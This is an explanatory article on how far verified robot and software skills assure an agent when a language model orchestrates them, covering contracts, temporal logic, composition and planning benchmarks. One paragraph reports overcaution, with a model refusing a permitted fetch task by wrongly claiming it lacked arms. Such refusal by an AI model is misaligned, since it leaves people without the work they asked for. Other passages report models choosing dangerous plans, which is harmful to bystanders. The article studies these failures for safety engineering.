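# Verified skills under an unverified orchestrator: what is assured when a language model chooses and orders them

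## What is a verified skill, and what does an orchestrator do with it?

Engineers often build autonomous agents, whether robots or programs that operate a computer, out of skills. A skill is a reusable behaviour with a defined start and end, such as "go to the ward" or "send this file". A separate component, the orchestrator, decides which skill runs next and with what arguments (which ward, which file). This division appeals to people who care about safety because a single skill is small enough to study by itself. An engineer can prove something about it, or run it a few hundred times and count the failures, and then reuse it in many tasks. The orchestrator is harder to study, and since 2022 it has increasingly been a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, whose choices nobody has verified. Robotics, software engineering and formal logic all bear on how much of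 the skills' assurance still holds when such a model combines them.

A hospital robot illustrates the terms. It works at a dock, a ward and a pharmacy, and must pass through the ward to travel between the other two. It delivers medicine at the pharmacy, collects waste on the ward and charges at the dock. Each move between neighbouring places uses one unit of battery, and so does each delivery. A delivery run that starts and ends at the dock therefore uses five units, two for the moves out, one for the delivery and two for the moves back.

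### Skills and contracts

The usual definition of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), Sutton, Precup and Singh wanted to treat "open the door" as one choice even though it takes many motor commands. They called such a unit an option and defined it by three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs. The termination condition β gives, for every state, the probability that the option stops there.

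One of their examples is a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. The policy needs to cover only the states in which the charger is in sight, and β equals 1 when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The option therefore terminates in the same way whether it succeeds or fails. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, generalises the point. A skill may stop because it succeeded, because it ran out of time or because something went wrong, so termination alone cannot establish the intended effect.

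A contract provides the missing promise. The idea comes from a notation that C. A. R. Hoare introduced in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* in 1969. He wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes. In a skill's contract, Q is the skill, P is its entry condition, and R is its exit condition. For the hospital robot, one contract has the entry condition "at the ward, with at least one unit of battery", the skill "go to the pharmacy", and the exit condition "at the pharmacy, with one unit less".

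Hoare's triple describes the result only "provided that the program successfully terminates", so a skill that never stops satisfies any triple. The triple also doesn't cover what happens while the skill runs, and a robot can do harm on the way to a correct final position. A skill's contract therefore needs to list the rules that the skill keeps while it runs, for instance that the robot stops for people in the corridor. In practice it needs a time limit as well.

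Current systems follow this pattern with variations. *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) keeps the options triple almost unchanged. A skill ends when the state reaches a subgoal, such as a pose for grasping or pouring, and execution passes to the next skill in the program. *Learning to Compose* (2026) gives each policy a precondition and a postcondition, both stated as geometric measurements that a robot can check with its sensors. In *Physical AI* (2026), a language model proposes the skill and its arguments, and separate checks against the contract determine whether the skill may start and whether it has finished. Those checks use timestamped evidence because a target position that was accurate at the start of an approach can be out of date before the arm arrives.

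Software agents have begun to adopt contracts too. *Skill-V* (2026) describes a skill library in which each entry has a statement of the skill's purpose, a procedure, and an executable rubric, which is a set of criteria that a program can test against what the agent did. However, a skill may enter the library with an empty rubric, and it then guides the agent before anything tests it. For robots, *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical machines, still describes a checked contract for each learned skill as an open problem.

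### What backs a contract

People call skills "verified" on evidence that varies widely in strength. Strictly, a verified skill is one whose contract has some definite backing, and the term means little unless we know what that backing is.

The strictest backing is a proof that the contract holds in every behaviour of a model, a mathematical description of the skill and its surroundings. Such proofs often come from model checking, in which an algorithm searches all behaviours of a finite model for one that breaks the specification, meaning the rules and goals written in a machine-readable formal language. *VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) applied this to skills that a language model had written for a ground robot and a quadcopter. Each skill comes with a labelling function, which translates robot states, sensor readings and commands into propositions such as "person observed". The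 model checker first tests whether the skill's own rule is consistent with the general safety rules. It then checks the plans (sequences or programs of calls, written down before they run) that a second language model writes under the skill's guidance. When a plan fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which the system uses to rewrite the skill.

The proof depends on the accuracy of the model it uses. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the correctness of the labelling, which the system generates automatically. Hoare had placed the same kind of condition on program proofs, which cover the running program only if the implementation of the programming language obeys the axioms used in the proof. In *VASO*, the refined skills reached 97.2% compliance with the formal specifications, a rate measured over generated plans. The proof covers each plan that passed, but not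 the next plan that the same skill helps to produce.

Where chance plays a part, the natural promise is a lower bound on the probability of success. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, give each skill c a set of entry states I, a set of exit states F, a time limit T and a policy π. Their contract reads:

P(the skill reaches F within T steps, starting from s, under π) ≥ p, for every s in I.

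The words "for every" mean that the contract's bound must hold even from the worst starting point. Suppose "go to the ward" succeeds 99% of the time from nine of its ten possible starting points and 40% of the time from the tenth, which is behind a heavy door. Its average success rate across the ten is about 93%, but the contract's bound can be no higher than 40%, because an orchestrator may call the skill from behind the door every time.

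A statistical test over sampled starts is weaker and far more common. Neary and colleagues themselves use one, since the true worst-case success probability of a learned policy is unknown. In their experiments, a simulated agent crosses a labyrinth with one skill for each room, and they estimate each skill's success rate from 300 trial runs whose starting states they draw at random from the entry set. The test can expose a bad skill. For example, one that had to cross a room containing lava needed a success rate of 0.97 but reached an estimated 0.88 after using up its training budget. If all 300 runs succeed, a binomial calculation shows, at 95% confidence, that the average success rate over starts drawn this way is above roughly 99%. The skill could still fail nearly always from a rare start. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, particularly in a version of the labyrinth with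 a continuous state space, where each skill has infinitely many entry states.

For the hospital robot, "the move to the ward is verified" might mean that no path in a map of the corridor leads to a collision. It might also mean that the robot arrives with probability at least 0.99 from wherever it may start, or that it arrived in 300 out of 300 trials. An orchestrator that calls the skill from an unusual position can rely on the probability bound, and on the proof if the map is right, but the trials provide relatively little evidence about what will happen from that position.

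### Four kinds of orchestrator

The oldest kind of orchestrator is a search algorithm over symbolic actions. Quartey gives the standard formulation, which goes back to the 1971 system STRIPS. A state s is the set of facts currently true. Each action A has a set of preconditions Pre(A), a set of facts it adds, Add(A), and a set it deletes, Del(A). The action is available when Pre(A) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state (s \ Del(A)) ∪ Add(A). For the hospital robot, "go to the pharmacy" with three units of charge requires the facts *at ward* and *charge 3*, deletes both, and adds *at pharmacy* and *charge 2*. The algorithm looks for a sequence in which every action is available when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. Given the goal "medicine delivered and robot at the dock", it finds the five-step run described above, or reports that none exists if the battery starts too low. A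 plan found this way is valid within the model, but the robot will still fail if the pharmacy door is locked and the model has no facts about doors.

A second approach replaces the search with a learned high-level policy. Sutton and colleagues defined a "policy over options", μ, which assigns a probability to each option that may start in the current state. The chosen option runs until it terminates, and then μ chooses again. The agent can learn μ from rewards, as it learns the skills themselves. The initiation sets are the only fixed limit on what μ may choose, so a robot trained to maximise deliveries could learn to skip charging if the rewards made that worthwhile and its low battery did not rule out the next skill. Neary and colleagues instead compute the choice of skills from an explicit probabilistic model, partly so that they can analyse the result.

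In the third arrangement, a language model receives the instruction and a list of skills, chooses one skill, receives the result, and then chooses the next. Modern systems usually require each choice to be a typed tool call, which gives the skill's name and arguments in a format that software can parse. There is no complete plan to inspect in advance, because each choice takes effect as soon as the model makes it.

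In the fourth arrangement, the language model writes a whole program of skill calls, with loops and branches, such as "go to the ward; if the waste bin is full, collect it; otherwise continue to the pharmacy". A person or a checker can read the program before it runs, store it and run it again.

Which of the two language-model designs completes more tasks depends on how much the model sees between its choices. Li and colleagues collect comparisons of the two. In one, with a system called URAI, programs written entirely in advance succeeded in 24% of cases, while agents that used the same tools but decided what to do after each call succeeded in 56%. Another, PyRUA-Lean, gave a code-writing agent and a tool-calling agent the same number of model calls on 700 simulated task instances, with one run per instance. The code-writing agent, which wrote its code in successive pieces and could react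 to results along the way, succeeded on 71.7%, against 63.1% for the tool-calling agent. A complete program fixed before the first movement is the easiest to inspect beforehand, but it had the lowest success rate of the four arrangements.

Language models came into this role through robotics. In 2022 SayCan had a language model score descriptions of a robot's existing skills by how well each fitted the instruction. It weighted each score by a learned estimate of whether the skill could succeed from the current state, and the robot ran the skill with the highest weighted score. Inner Monologue, also from 2022, fed the outcome of each step back to the model as text. Code as Policies then had the model write Python programs that called perception and control functions. On long tasks with unfamiliar instructions, these programs succeeded 80% of the time, against 64% for a language model that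 planned in ordinary words. According to Li and colleagues, general-purpose coding agents built for software repositories have been doing this work on robots since 2026.

Systems from 2025 and 2026 use both designs. In Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025), a reasoning model calls as a tool a vision-language-action model, which is a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion. Harness VLA and Pigey (both 2026) issue structured calls one at a time, choosing between a vision-language-action model and conventional grasping and placing routines. HyMeS keeps the orchestration in code, with a program that tracks what has happened and steers a frozen vision-language-action model accordingly. OpenRUA gives the coding agent Claude Code a terminal and the robot's software interface and lets it write most of what it needs. ASPIRE runs Claude Code and Codex inside a harness designed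 for robots. Software agents have the same structure when they call tools through a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol or draw on a library like the one in *Skill-V*. ASPIRE's library and many libraries for software agents store skills as written instructions that a language model must interpret before anything runs.

### Traces and the rules that apply to them

To judge whether an agent behaved safely, we need a trace, which is a record of what was true and what was done at each step of a run. Engineers record it as a log of skill calls, arguments, return values and camera images. A labelling function, such as the one in *VASO*, turns this log into the form logicians use, a sequence σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, … in which each entry is the set of propositions true at that step.

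Rules about traces need a language that can express order in time. The most widely used is linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- G ("always"): G ¬(battery empty ∧ ¬at dock) means that the battery never runs out away from the dock.
- F ("eventually"): F (medicine delivered) means that at some step the delivery happens.
- X ("next"): G (person observed → X stop), a rule for the ground robot in *VASO*, means that whenever the robot observes a person, it stops at the following step.

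The formulas are short and easy to misread. F (at ward ∧ F at pharmacy) requires the robot to visit the ward and then the pharmacy, but it also allows a visit to the pharmacy before the first visit to the ward. Quartey discusses the same problem using a kitchen and a fridge. The operators also count steps in the trace, not seconds. If the trace has one entry per motor command, "X stop" requires the robot to stop within a fraction of a second. If it has one entry per skill call, the robot can finish crossing the corridor first and still comply.

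Most requirements on an agent are safety properties, liveness properties, or a combination of the two. A safety property is a rule whose violations always show up at some finite point of a trace, such as "the battery never runs out away from the dock". A liveness property requires that something eventually happens. No finite trace can show that it has been broken, since a robot that has not yet returned to the dock might return later. A finite trace can confirm that a delivery has happened, but, as Quartey notes, a run that has been safe so far cannot establish that it will remain safe forever. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Deliver the medicine within ten steps" is a safety property because by step ten it is clear whether the robot has broken it.

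A bad prefix of a property is a finite trace whose every continuation violates that property. A property is a safety property exactly when every trace that violates it starts with a bad prefix.

| Step | Place | Battery | Skill called |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | 3 | go to the ward |
| 1 | ward | 2 | go to the pharmacy |
| 2 | pharmacy | 1 | deliver medicine |
| 3 | pharmacy | 0 | none |

The trace up to step 3 is a bad prefix for the battery rule because the battery is empty while the robot is at the pharmacy, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo that. The trace up to step 2 is not a bad prefix, since the robot could wait at the pharmacy forever with its last unit of charge and never break the rule. But the dock is two moves away, so the robot can't get home. "Eventually at the dock" is still open at step 2 under the logic alone, because the definition allows any continuation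 that one could write down, including one in which the robot reaches the dock without using any battery. We can tell that the requirement is already lost only by using a model of the robot in which moves use charge.

At every step in that table, the robot met the entry condition of the skill it ran, since it was in the right place with at least one unit of charge, and every skill achieved its exit condition. The contracts all held, and the mistake was in the order of the calls, which the orchestrator chose.

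## Why might verifying the skills leave the hardest part undone?

Every skill met its contract in the hospital robot's failed run, so more work on the individual skills would not have prevented the failure. Whether this was a rare accident or a general weakness depends on how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the orchestrator's choices rather than from its skills.

### Why engineers want skill libraries

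A team verifies each skill once, and the agent can then use it in any number of tasks. Quartey's example is a household robot that can carry a red book from the table to the sofa because it can approach, pick up and place objects. If someone later asks for the book and a vase, the robot applies the same action models to different objects. Nobody has to write a procedure for the new request, and the evidence about each skill still applies.

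A library also makes maintenance easier. When a team changes one skill, it can verify that skill again and keep the evidence for the others. A single vision-language-action model isn't divided into skills, so any retraining puts all earlier test results in doubt.

Reusing skills may also improve performance. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which the robot system ASPIRE gained a skill library and an engine for inspecting and re-running its programs. Its average success rate on the manipulation benchmark LIBERO-PRO rose from 14% to 62%. Because ASPIRE gained both at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the library.

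### The objection

The doubt about skill libraries can be put as an argument. A certificate here means whatever backs a skill's contract.

1. A general agent can do many tasks because it chooses different skills, and puts them in a different order, for different requests.
2. The orchestrator makes those choices, and when the orchestrator is a language model, it has no certificate.
3. A skill's certificate covers what happens between the start and end of that skill, provided that its entry condition holds. It does not cover the decision to run the skill.
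4. Therefore, assurance about the agent's general behaviour rests on a component that has no certificate.

Premise 3 follows from the definition of a contract. Premise 1 is hard to deny for any agent that people value for the range of things it can do, although it matters little for a robot that repeats the same round every night. Premise 2 describes current practice, which could change. The conclusion is only that the skills' certificates do not together provide assurance about the whole agent. They remain necessary, because a perfect orchestrator with unreliable skills would still drop things and run into people.

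Twenty certificates can cover an agent's 20 skills, but none of them covers a plan as a whole. The agent can form 20¹⁰ different sequences of ten calls, which is about 10 trillion plans, and a computer that checked 1,000 plans per second would need about 325 years to get through them. If each skill also accepts any of five arguments, the number of plans is 10²⁰.

The number of possible sequences exaggerates the difficulty, because entry conditions rule out most of them. The hospital robot has six skills (three moves, delivering, collecting waste and charging), so there are about 60 million sequences of ten calls. If we ignore the battery and let the robot repeat any job, only 5,741 of these can run from the dock, since the robot can't deliver medicine on the ward or jump from the dock to the pharmacy. Many of these pass through the same few states, so a model checker needn't list them all.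 But the remaining sequences include useful rounds, rounds that strand the robot, and a night of travelling back and forth between the dock and the ward. The contracts allow all of them, except any that need more battery than the robot has.

### Six duties, and what a certificate contributes to each

Choosing skills involves several tasks, and skill certificates help with some more than others. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example instruction "Place down the knife, a child is nearby". Putting the knife on the table satisfies the literal request but leaves the knife within the child's reach, while putting it in a drawer satisfies the request safely. A placing skill with a flawless certificate would carry out either plan equally well.

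| Duty of the orchestrator | Example | What a skill certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | The speaker wants the knife out of the child's reach | Nothing |
| Judge the present state | Is the robot on the ward, and how much charge does it have? | It identifies the condition to check, and assumes that the condition holds |
| Choose skills that achieve the goal | A delivery requires a trip to the pharmacy | Exit conditions list what each skill brings about |
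| Order them without breaking rules that span several skills | Keep enough charge for the journey home | It covers only the rules that each skill keeps while it runs |
| Finish | Return to the dock after the delivery | A time limit ends each skill, but not the whole run |
| Notice when no skill fits | A patient has fallen, and the robot can only deliver, collect and charge | A failed entry condition stops a skill that cannot start, but not one that can start and is irrelevant |

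The fourth duty arises for software agents too. Suppose an office agent has one skill for reading a customer's record and another for sending a file. Both skills can meet their contracts every time and the agent can still send a confidential record to an outside address. The harm comes from combining the skills, and neither contract mentions the other skill.

The sixth duty is easy to overlook because there is always some skill on the menu to run. In the fallen patient example, the entry condition for "deliver medicine" may well be true, but the correct response is to call a person. If the library has no skill for that, the orchestrator has to detect that none of its options is good enough.

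### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the orchestrator acts through a small, discrete interface of short, readable tool calls, whereas a network that controls motors directly produces a stream of numbers that nobody can read for intent. Software can record each call, compare it with a rule and block it before anything moves, and the software's designer doesn't need to know how the language model works. The premises still stand, but assurance can come from checking the orchestrator's choices instead of the orchestrator itself. But a check needs a written rule and the relevant facts. "Place the knife on the table" is a well-formed call, and a filter will let it through unless someone has written a rule about knives and children and the robot knows that a child is there.

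Some properties hold whatever the orchestrator chooses. A rule holds throughout a run if it holds at the start, every skill keeps it, and nothing else happens between skills. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a wheeled robot. One model approached some stairs to photograph them as a warning to the researchers, misjudged the movement and drove the robot over the edge. A driving skill proven never to cross edges would have made that mistake harmless.

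Engineers can sometimes extend this approach to rules that span several skills. The hospital robot would never strand itself if "deliver medicine" required three units of charge, one for the delivery and two for the trip back to the dock, and if every other skill had a similar reserve. But the contract for delivering medicine then depends on where the dock is, so someone has to rewrite it if the hospital moves the dock or the robot moves to another hospital. This makes the library safer but less reusable. Such changes to the contracts also don't help when the orchestrator misunderstands a request.

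The last reply is to replace the language model with a simpler orchestrator. A fixed program or a search algorithm is enough for a nightly medicine round, and an engineer can analyse either of them. This makes premise 2 false for the tasks it covers, but it undermines premise 1, because the agent can now do only what someone anticipated and modelled. A simpler orchestrator also isn't always easier to verify. Sharrock and colleagues note that robotics companies already use relatively small language models as orchestrators, such as the 7-billion-parameter model in Figure's Helix system. This reduces delay, but a network of that size is still far beyond what we know how to verify. They also argue that today's robot demonstrations are limited mainly by the skills, and that the orchestrator will matter more as the skills improve.

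### How well do language models choose among working skills?

The objection would matter less in practice if language models almost never chose badly. Formal planning problems test this most clearly because every action does exactly what its description says, so any failure comes from the model's choice of actions.

Poor early results on PlanBench, a planning benchmark from 2023, led many researchers to conclude that language models could not plan at all, even though its tasks in Blocksworld (a block-stacking puzzle) had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. Those results are now outdated. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash solves about 97% of tasks across four PlanBench datasets without help. GPT-5.4 does much worse on its own, but it solves every task in three of the four datasets when it uses a pipeline based on a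 formal planning language.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a harder comparison in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of objects, and used a separate program to validate every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best conventional search program, with 30 minutes per task, solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-3.5 had solved none. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

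This is strong evidence that the best models can choose and order actions to reach a stated goal, but it is not a guarantee that they will. Success varied widely by domain. In Rovers, a resource-management domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 tasks, while an older search program solved 34. Corrêa and colleagues also point out that language models are neither sound nor complete, meaning they may return an invalid plan, which the validator was there to catch, and may miss a plan that exists.

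Failures can also come with little warning. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems of increasing size. The model found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while the search programs, limited to 60 seconds, stopped finding plans at around 25. Beyond a certain size the model began to fail intermittently, and it solved about 58% of the series overall. Only 21% of the problems in the series received an optimal plan, which doesn't fit neatly with the paper's description of a jump from optimal plans to complete failure. An engineer who watched the model succeed on large problems would have had little basis for predicting which one it would get wrong.

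#### Dangers that nobody mentions

A plan can reach its stated goal and still be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues built DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 tasks in which a robot can reach the goal by a safe plan or a dangerous one. The model receives the available actions and the relevant facts, such as a child being near the table, but isn't told which actions are dangerous. A program then checks whether the model's plan works and whether it triggers a danger.

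The main results cover 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of them, but more than 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best safe success rate, the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule, but almost one in five of its working plans triggered a danger, as did more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

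Zhang and colleagues separate the two abilities with a simple approximation:

safe success rate ≈ F × SI

F is the share of tasks for which the plan works, and SI is the share of plans that avoid danger, whether or not they work. The formula fits all 23 models closely, which suggests that planning ability and danger avoidance behave almost as independent skills. Among open models, going from 3 billion to 405 billion parameters raised F from 0.5% to 52.5%, but SI only from 41.4% to 52.0%. The larger models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Three proprietary reasoning models reached an SI between 71% and 81%, so the weakness isn't inevitable, but published descriptions of their training don't explain the difference.

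In one of their smaller experiments, they added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks without changing any of the dangers. The safe success rate fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points across seven models. GPT-5-mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its safe success rate fell by 22.9 points. An orchestrator with a growing skill library is in much the same position, because most of the skills are irrelevant to any one request. Adding a skill may therefore make the orchestrator's choices less safe, even if the skill has its own certificate.

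These rates probably overstate how often a model would plan dangerously in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues picked the harder tasks because a panel of seven models had struggled with them, and a real operator could tell the model about known dangers. But the models had a complete and accurate description of the scene, which real robots lack.

#### Rules that apply to a whole plan

Stating the rules helps only if the model can follow them. Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LexiCon* with rules that cover an entire plan, such as "the green door stays locked". In one example, that rule and two others lengthened the plan from four actions to 14. They used 150 problems in each of five simulated environments, with one to ten rules per problem, all written in plain English.

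Performance fell steeply as the number of rules grew. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 found an optimal plan for 76% of problems with one rule, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten, and GPT-5 also declined. With ten rules, most models failed to produce any valid plan, optimal or not, for most problems. Part of the decline occurred because extra rules make the shortest solution longer. The test used models from 2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

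The kinds of error matter as much as the totals. One of o3's plans had the agent try to pick up a box it wasn't facing, which a check on the entry condition of "pick up" would catch. One of DeepSeek R1's plans broke the rule that the box must end up in a particular room. Every action in a plan like that could satisfy its own contract, so catching the error would require checking the plan as a whole.

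#### Robots and software with working tools

Butter-Bench tests language models in a real building rather than on symbolic problems. Sharrock and colleagues used a small wheeled robot with standard software for mapping, navigation and obstacle avoidance. At each step the model picked one action, such as navigating to a point, taking a photograph, sending a message or docking. Six models each attempted six tasks, five times per task. Three people attempted the same tasks with the same tools through a web interface, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

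| Task | Best model result | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% (three models) | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% (Grok 4) | 100% |
| Notice that a person has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person confirms taking the butter | 20% (three models) | 67% |
| Split a long route into short stages | 60% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 100% |
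| Complete the whole delivery | 40% (four models) | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average, 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Humans averaged 95%. The models did worst at judging the situation and knowing when a job was finished. In one run, the tools for sending a message and docking both worked, but Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and docked six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it.

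The samples are small, and two successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85%. Gemini's average comes from 30 runs, though, which is enough to put it well below the human score. The test also doesn't isolate the orchestrator perfectly, because the models had to steer over short distances. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but it got lost while turning for a better view and gave up. Sharrock and colleagues counted that as a failure, but they remark that gathering more information under uncertainty is generally desirable.

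Too much caution is also a failure. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter on the grounds that it had no arms, although its instructions explained what kind of robot it was controlling. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid working alongside people, calls the general problem "overcompliance", meaning excessive caution that disrupts the work.

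Butter-Bench tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. *Embodied Playground* (2026) cites about ten robot benchmarks from 2026, including one for agents given ready-made physical skills. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra on paired simulated and real manipulation tasks.

*Safe Planner* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence that safety can change while the skills stay the same, although it tested older models. GPT-4V chose among pre-trained skills for a simulated household robot. In one version, a separate network predicted how many collisions each skill would cause and gave GPT-4V a ranking in words, from safest to least safe. In the hardest scene, where the robot moved objects around a chair, the ranking reduced average collisions from 10.59 to 6.21, while the success rate barely changed (0.83 without the ranking and 0.82 with it).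 In the hard version of the table scene, collisions fell from 5.42 to 4.33, but success also fell, from 0.80 to 0.73. The simulator gave the model exact facts about the positions of objects, so the orchestrator had less to judge than it would in a real house.

Software agents face the same duties as robots, and their scores depend heavily on which duty a benchmark stresses. Scale Labs' live leaderboard for MCP Atlas, which tests the use of real tools through the Model Context Protocol, includes GPT-6 Astra and has a top score of 88.1%. On HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice missing information and ask a useful question about it, the top score is 79.7% and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%. HANDBOOK.md, listed on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, tests whether agents with working tools follow a company's written policies in five business areas. Its best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 52.3%. These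 benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring, so the gaps between their scores don't measure how much harder one duty is than another.

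## What do certificates for single skills prove about a sequence?

Language models misorder actions often enough that engineers want the skills' certificates to guarantee something about a whole run, whichever skills the model chooses and in whatever order. The certificates support some such guarantees, but only under extra conditions that are easy to overlook.

### The handoff rule

Hoare's 1969 paper already contains a rule for running one program after another. If P{Q₁}R₁ and R₁{Q₂}R both hold, then P{Q₁; Q₂}R holds too. Applied to skills with entry conditions P₁, …, Pₙ and exit conditions R₁, …, Rₙ, the rule requires that the run start in a state satisfying P₁ and that

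Rᵢ implies Pᵢ₊₁, for every i from 1 to n − 1.

Every skill then starts in a state where its contract applies, and the run ends in a state satisfying Rₙ. If each contract includes a time limit, the run takes no longer than the sum of those limits.

The rule is often easiest to apply backwards from the goal. The hospital robot needs one unit of battery when it leaves the ward to return to the dock, two when it leaves the pharmacy, three before it delivers the medicine, four when it leaves the ward for the pharmacy, and five when it leaves the dock. The robot in the failed run left the dock with three, so this calculation would have ruled out the plan before the robot moved.

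The rule depends on complete exit conditions. If the contract for "go to the pharmacy" guarantees only that the robot is at the pharmacy and omits its battery charge, we can't prove that "deliver medicine" may start, even if the robot always has enough charge. Exit conditions must therefore cover what a skill leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Logicians call the difficulty of specifying what stays unchanged the frame problem.

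The classic robotic application is *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999), by Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek. Their robot had to bat a thrown ball with a flat paddle until the ball came to rest on the paddle at a chosen place. An obstacle blocked the way, so the robot had to let go of the ball for a time to get it past. Each controller had a region of states from which it would bring the ball to its own target. The researchers pictured this region as a funnel with a wide mouth and a narrow outlet. One funnel can feed another if its outlet lies inside the other's mouth.

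They worked backwards here too, starting with the funnel that ended at the goal and adding others that fed into it, until the mouths together covered a large set of starting states. The robot then ran the controller closest to the goal among those whose mouth contained the current state. If something knocked the ball off course, the robot went back to an earlier funnel and continued from there.

In that system a short, fixed rule chose the controller, and the guarantee covered both the rule and the controllers. When a language model makes the choice, software can still test each skill's entry condition before the skill starts. These tests ensure that each skill's contract applies when the orchestrator uses it, but not that the sequence leads to the goal, since the robot that ran out of battery would have passed all of them.

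### Rules that hold in any order

For some rules, such as never driving over an edge, the order of the skills doesn't matter. Let S be the set of states that a rule allows. Suppose the run starts in S, and every skill stays in S when called from any permitted start in S with any arguments. Then the run stays in S through any number of calls in any order, because each skill ends in S and the next one starts there. Mathematicians call S an invariant set.

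This argument holds whether the orchestrator is a language model, a random number generator, or a language model that an attacker has taken over. If none of an office agent's file-handling skills ever writes outside one project folder, the agent never does either, whatever it decides to do. A library of 20 skills needs only 20 proofs for each rule, even though the skills can form trillions of plans, and each new skill adds only one proof per rule.

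One exception is enough to lose the guarantee. Many software agents have a general skill such as "run this command in a terminal", which can write to any folder the operating system allows. The proof about the other file skills is still correct, but it no longer proves anything about the agent. For the same reason, the orchestrator must be able to act only through the skills.

The argument also depends on skills running one at a time. Robots often move their base and arm together, and software agents may issue several calls at once. In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport explain why components that run together need a separate proof rule. Each component has to behave correctly only when its environment does, but each is also part of the others' environments. A careless proof could therefore be circular, with the arm's contract requiring a steady base and the base's contract requiring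 a folded arm. In a sequence, each skill has finished before the next one relies on it, so this circularity doesn't arise.

Invariant sets can't show that an agent finishes its work. A robot that never leaves its dock can stay in an invariant set without doing any work. *Safety and Liveness on Finite Words* (2025) recounts a theorem that any requirement in linear temporal logic splits into a safety part and a liveness part, and an invariant set covers only the safety part.

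### Two obedient skills that break a rule together

Suppose the hospital adds a hygiene rule, "once the robot has collected waste, it must never enter the pharmacy". If A stands for collecting waste and B for entering the pharmacy, the rule in linear temporal logic is

G(A → G ¬B).

"Collect waste" and "go to the pharmacy" each obey this rule when run alone, because the first never takes the robot into the pharmacy and the second never collects waste. The robot breaks the rule if it runs "collect waste" and then "go to the pharmacy", although the opposite order is fine.

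This is consistent with the result about invariant sets. Just after the robot collects waste, it has not yet broken the rule, but "go to the pharmacy" would then break it. That skill therefore doesn't keep the rule from every state in which the rule still holds, and only skills that do can run safely in any order. Testing the skill alone will miss the violation, because the robot starts the test with no history.

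The entry conditions do little to enforce the hygiene rule. They allow the hospital robot 5,741 sequences of ten calls, and 3,124 of these break the rule. Banning the pair "collect waste, go to the pharmacy" would not be enough, because the robot could still collect waste, go to the dock, charge, return to the ward and then go to the pharmacy. Every pair of consecutive calls in that run also appears in runs that keep the rule, so banning any of those pairs would block some of those runs too.

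Adding the missing memory to the state solves the problem. An engineer can give the robot a bit that records whether it has collected waste, and add "no waste collected" to the entry condition of "go to the pharmacy". Every skill then obeys the rule from every allowed state, so the order of the skills no longer matters. The same method works for any safety property in linear temporal logic, because a finite automaton can track how far a run has come towards breaking it. A complicated rule may need a very large automaton, however.

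Like the battery reserve, this repair makes the library less reusable, since a skill that only moves the robot now has a contract that mentions waste. The robot may also collect waste early in the night and then be unable to make its deliveries. The contracts prevent the violation, but the orchestrator still has to plan the night sensibly.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a related result about agents that pool their abilities. Suppose one agent has ability u₁, another has u₂, and these produce a forbidden ability f only together. Each agent is then safe alone, but the pair is not. The office agent that leaks a confidential record is an example. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that the example is deliberately minimal, but concludes that no architecture that validates components individually and then composes them has a formal guarantee of safety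 for the whole system. That is too strong, since a rule that every skill keeps from every allowed state is such a guarantee.

Spera's model also leaves out order. Once acquired, an ability stays available permanently, so the model treats a robot that visits the pharmacy before collecting waste the same as one that visits it afterwards. If collecting waste and entering the pharmacy were a forbidden pair, the model would classify any robot that can do both as unsafe. In return, the check takes little compute. A program starts with the agent's abilities, adds everything they jointly make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears.

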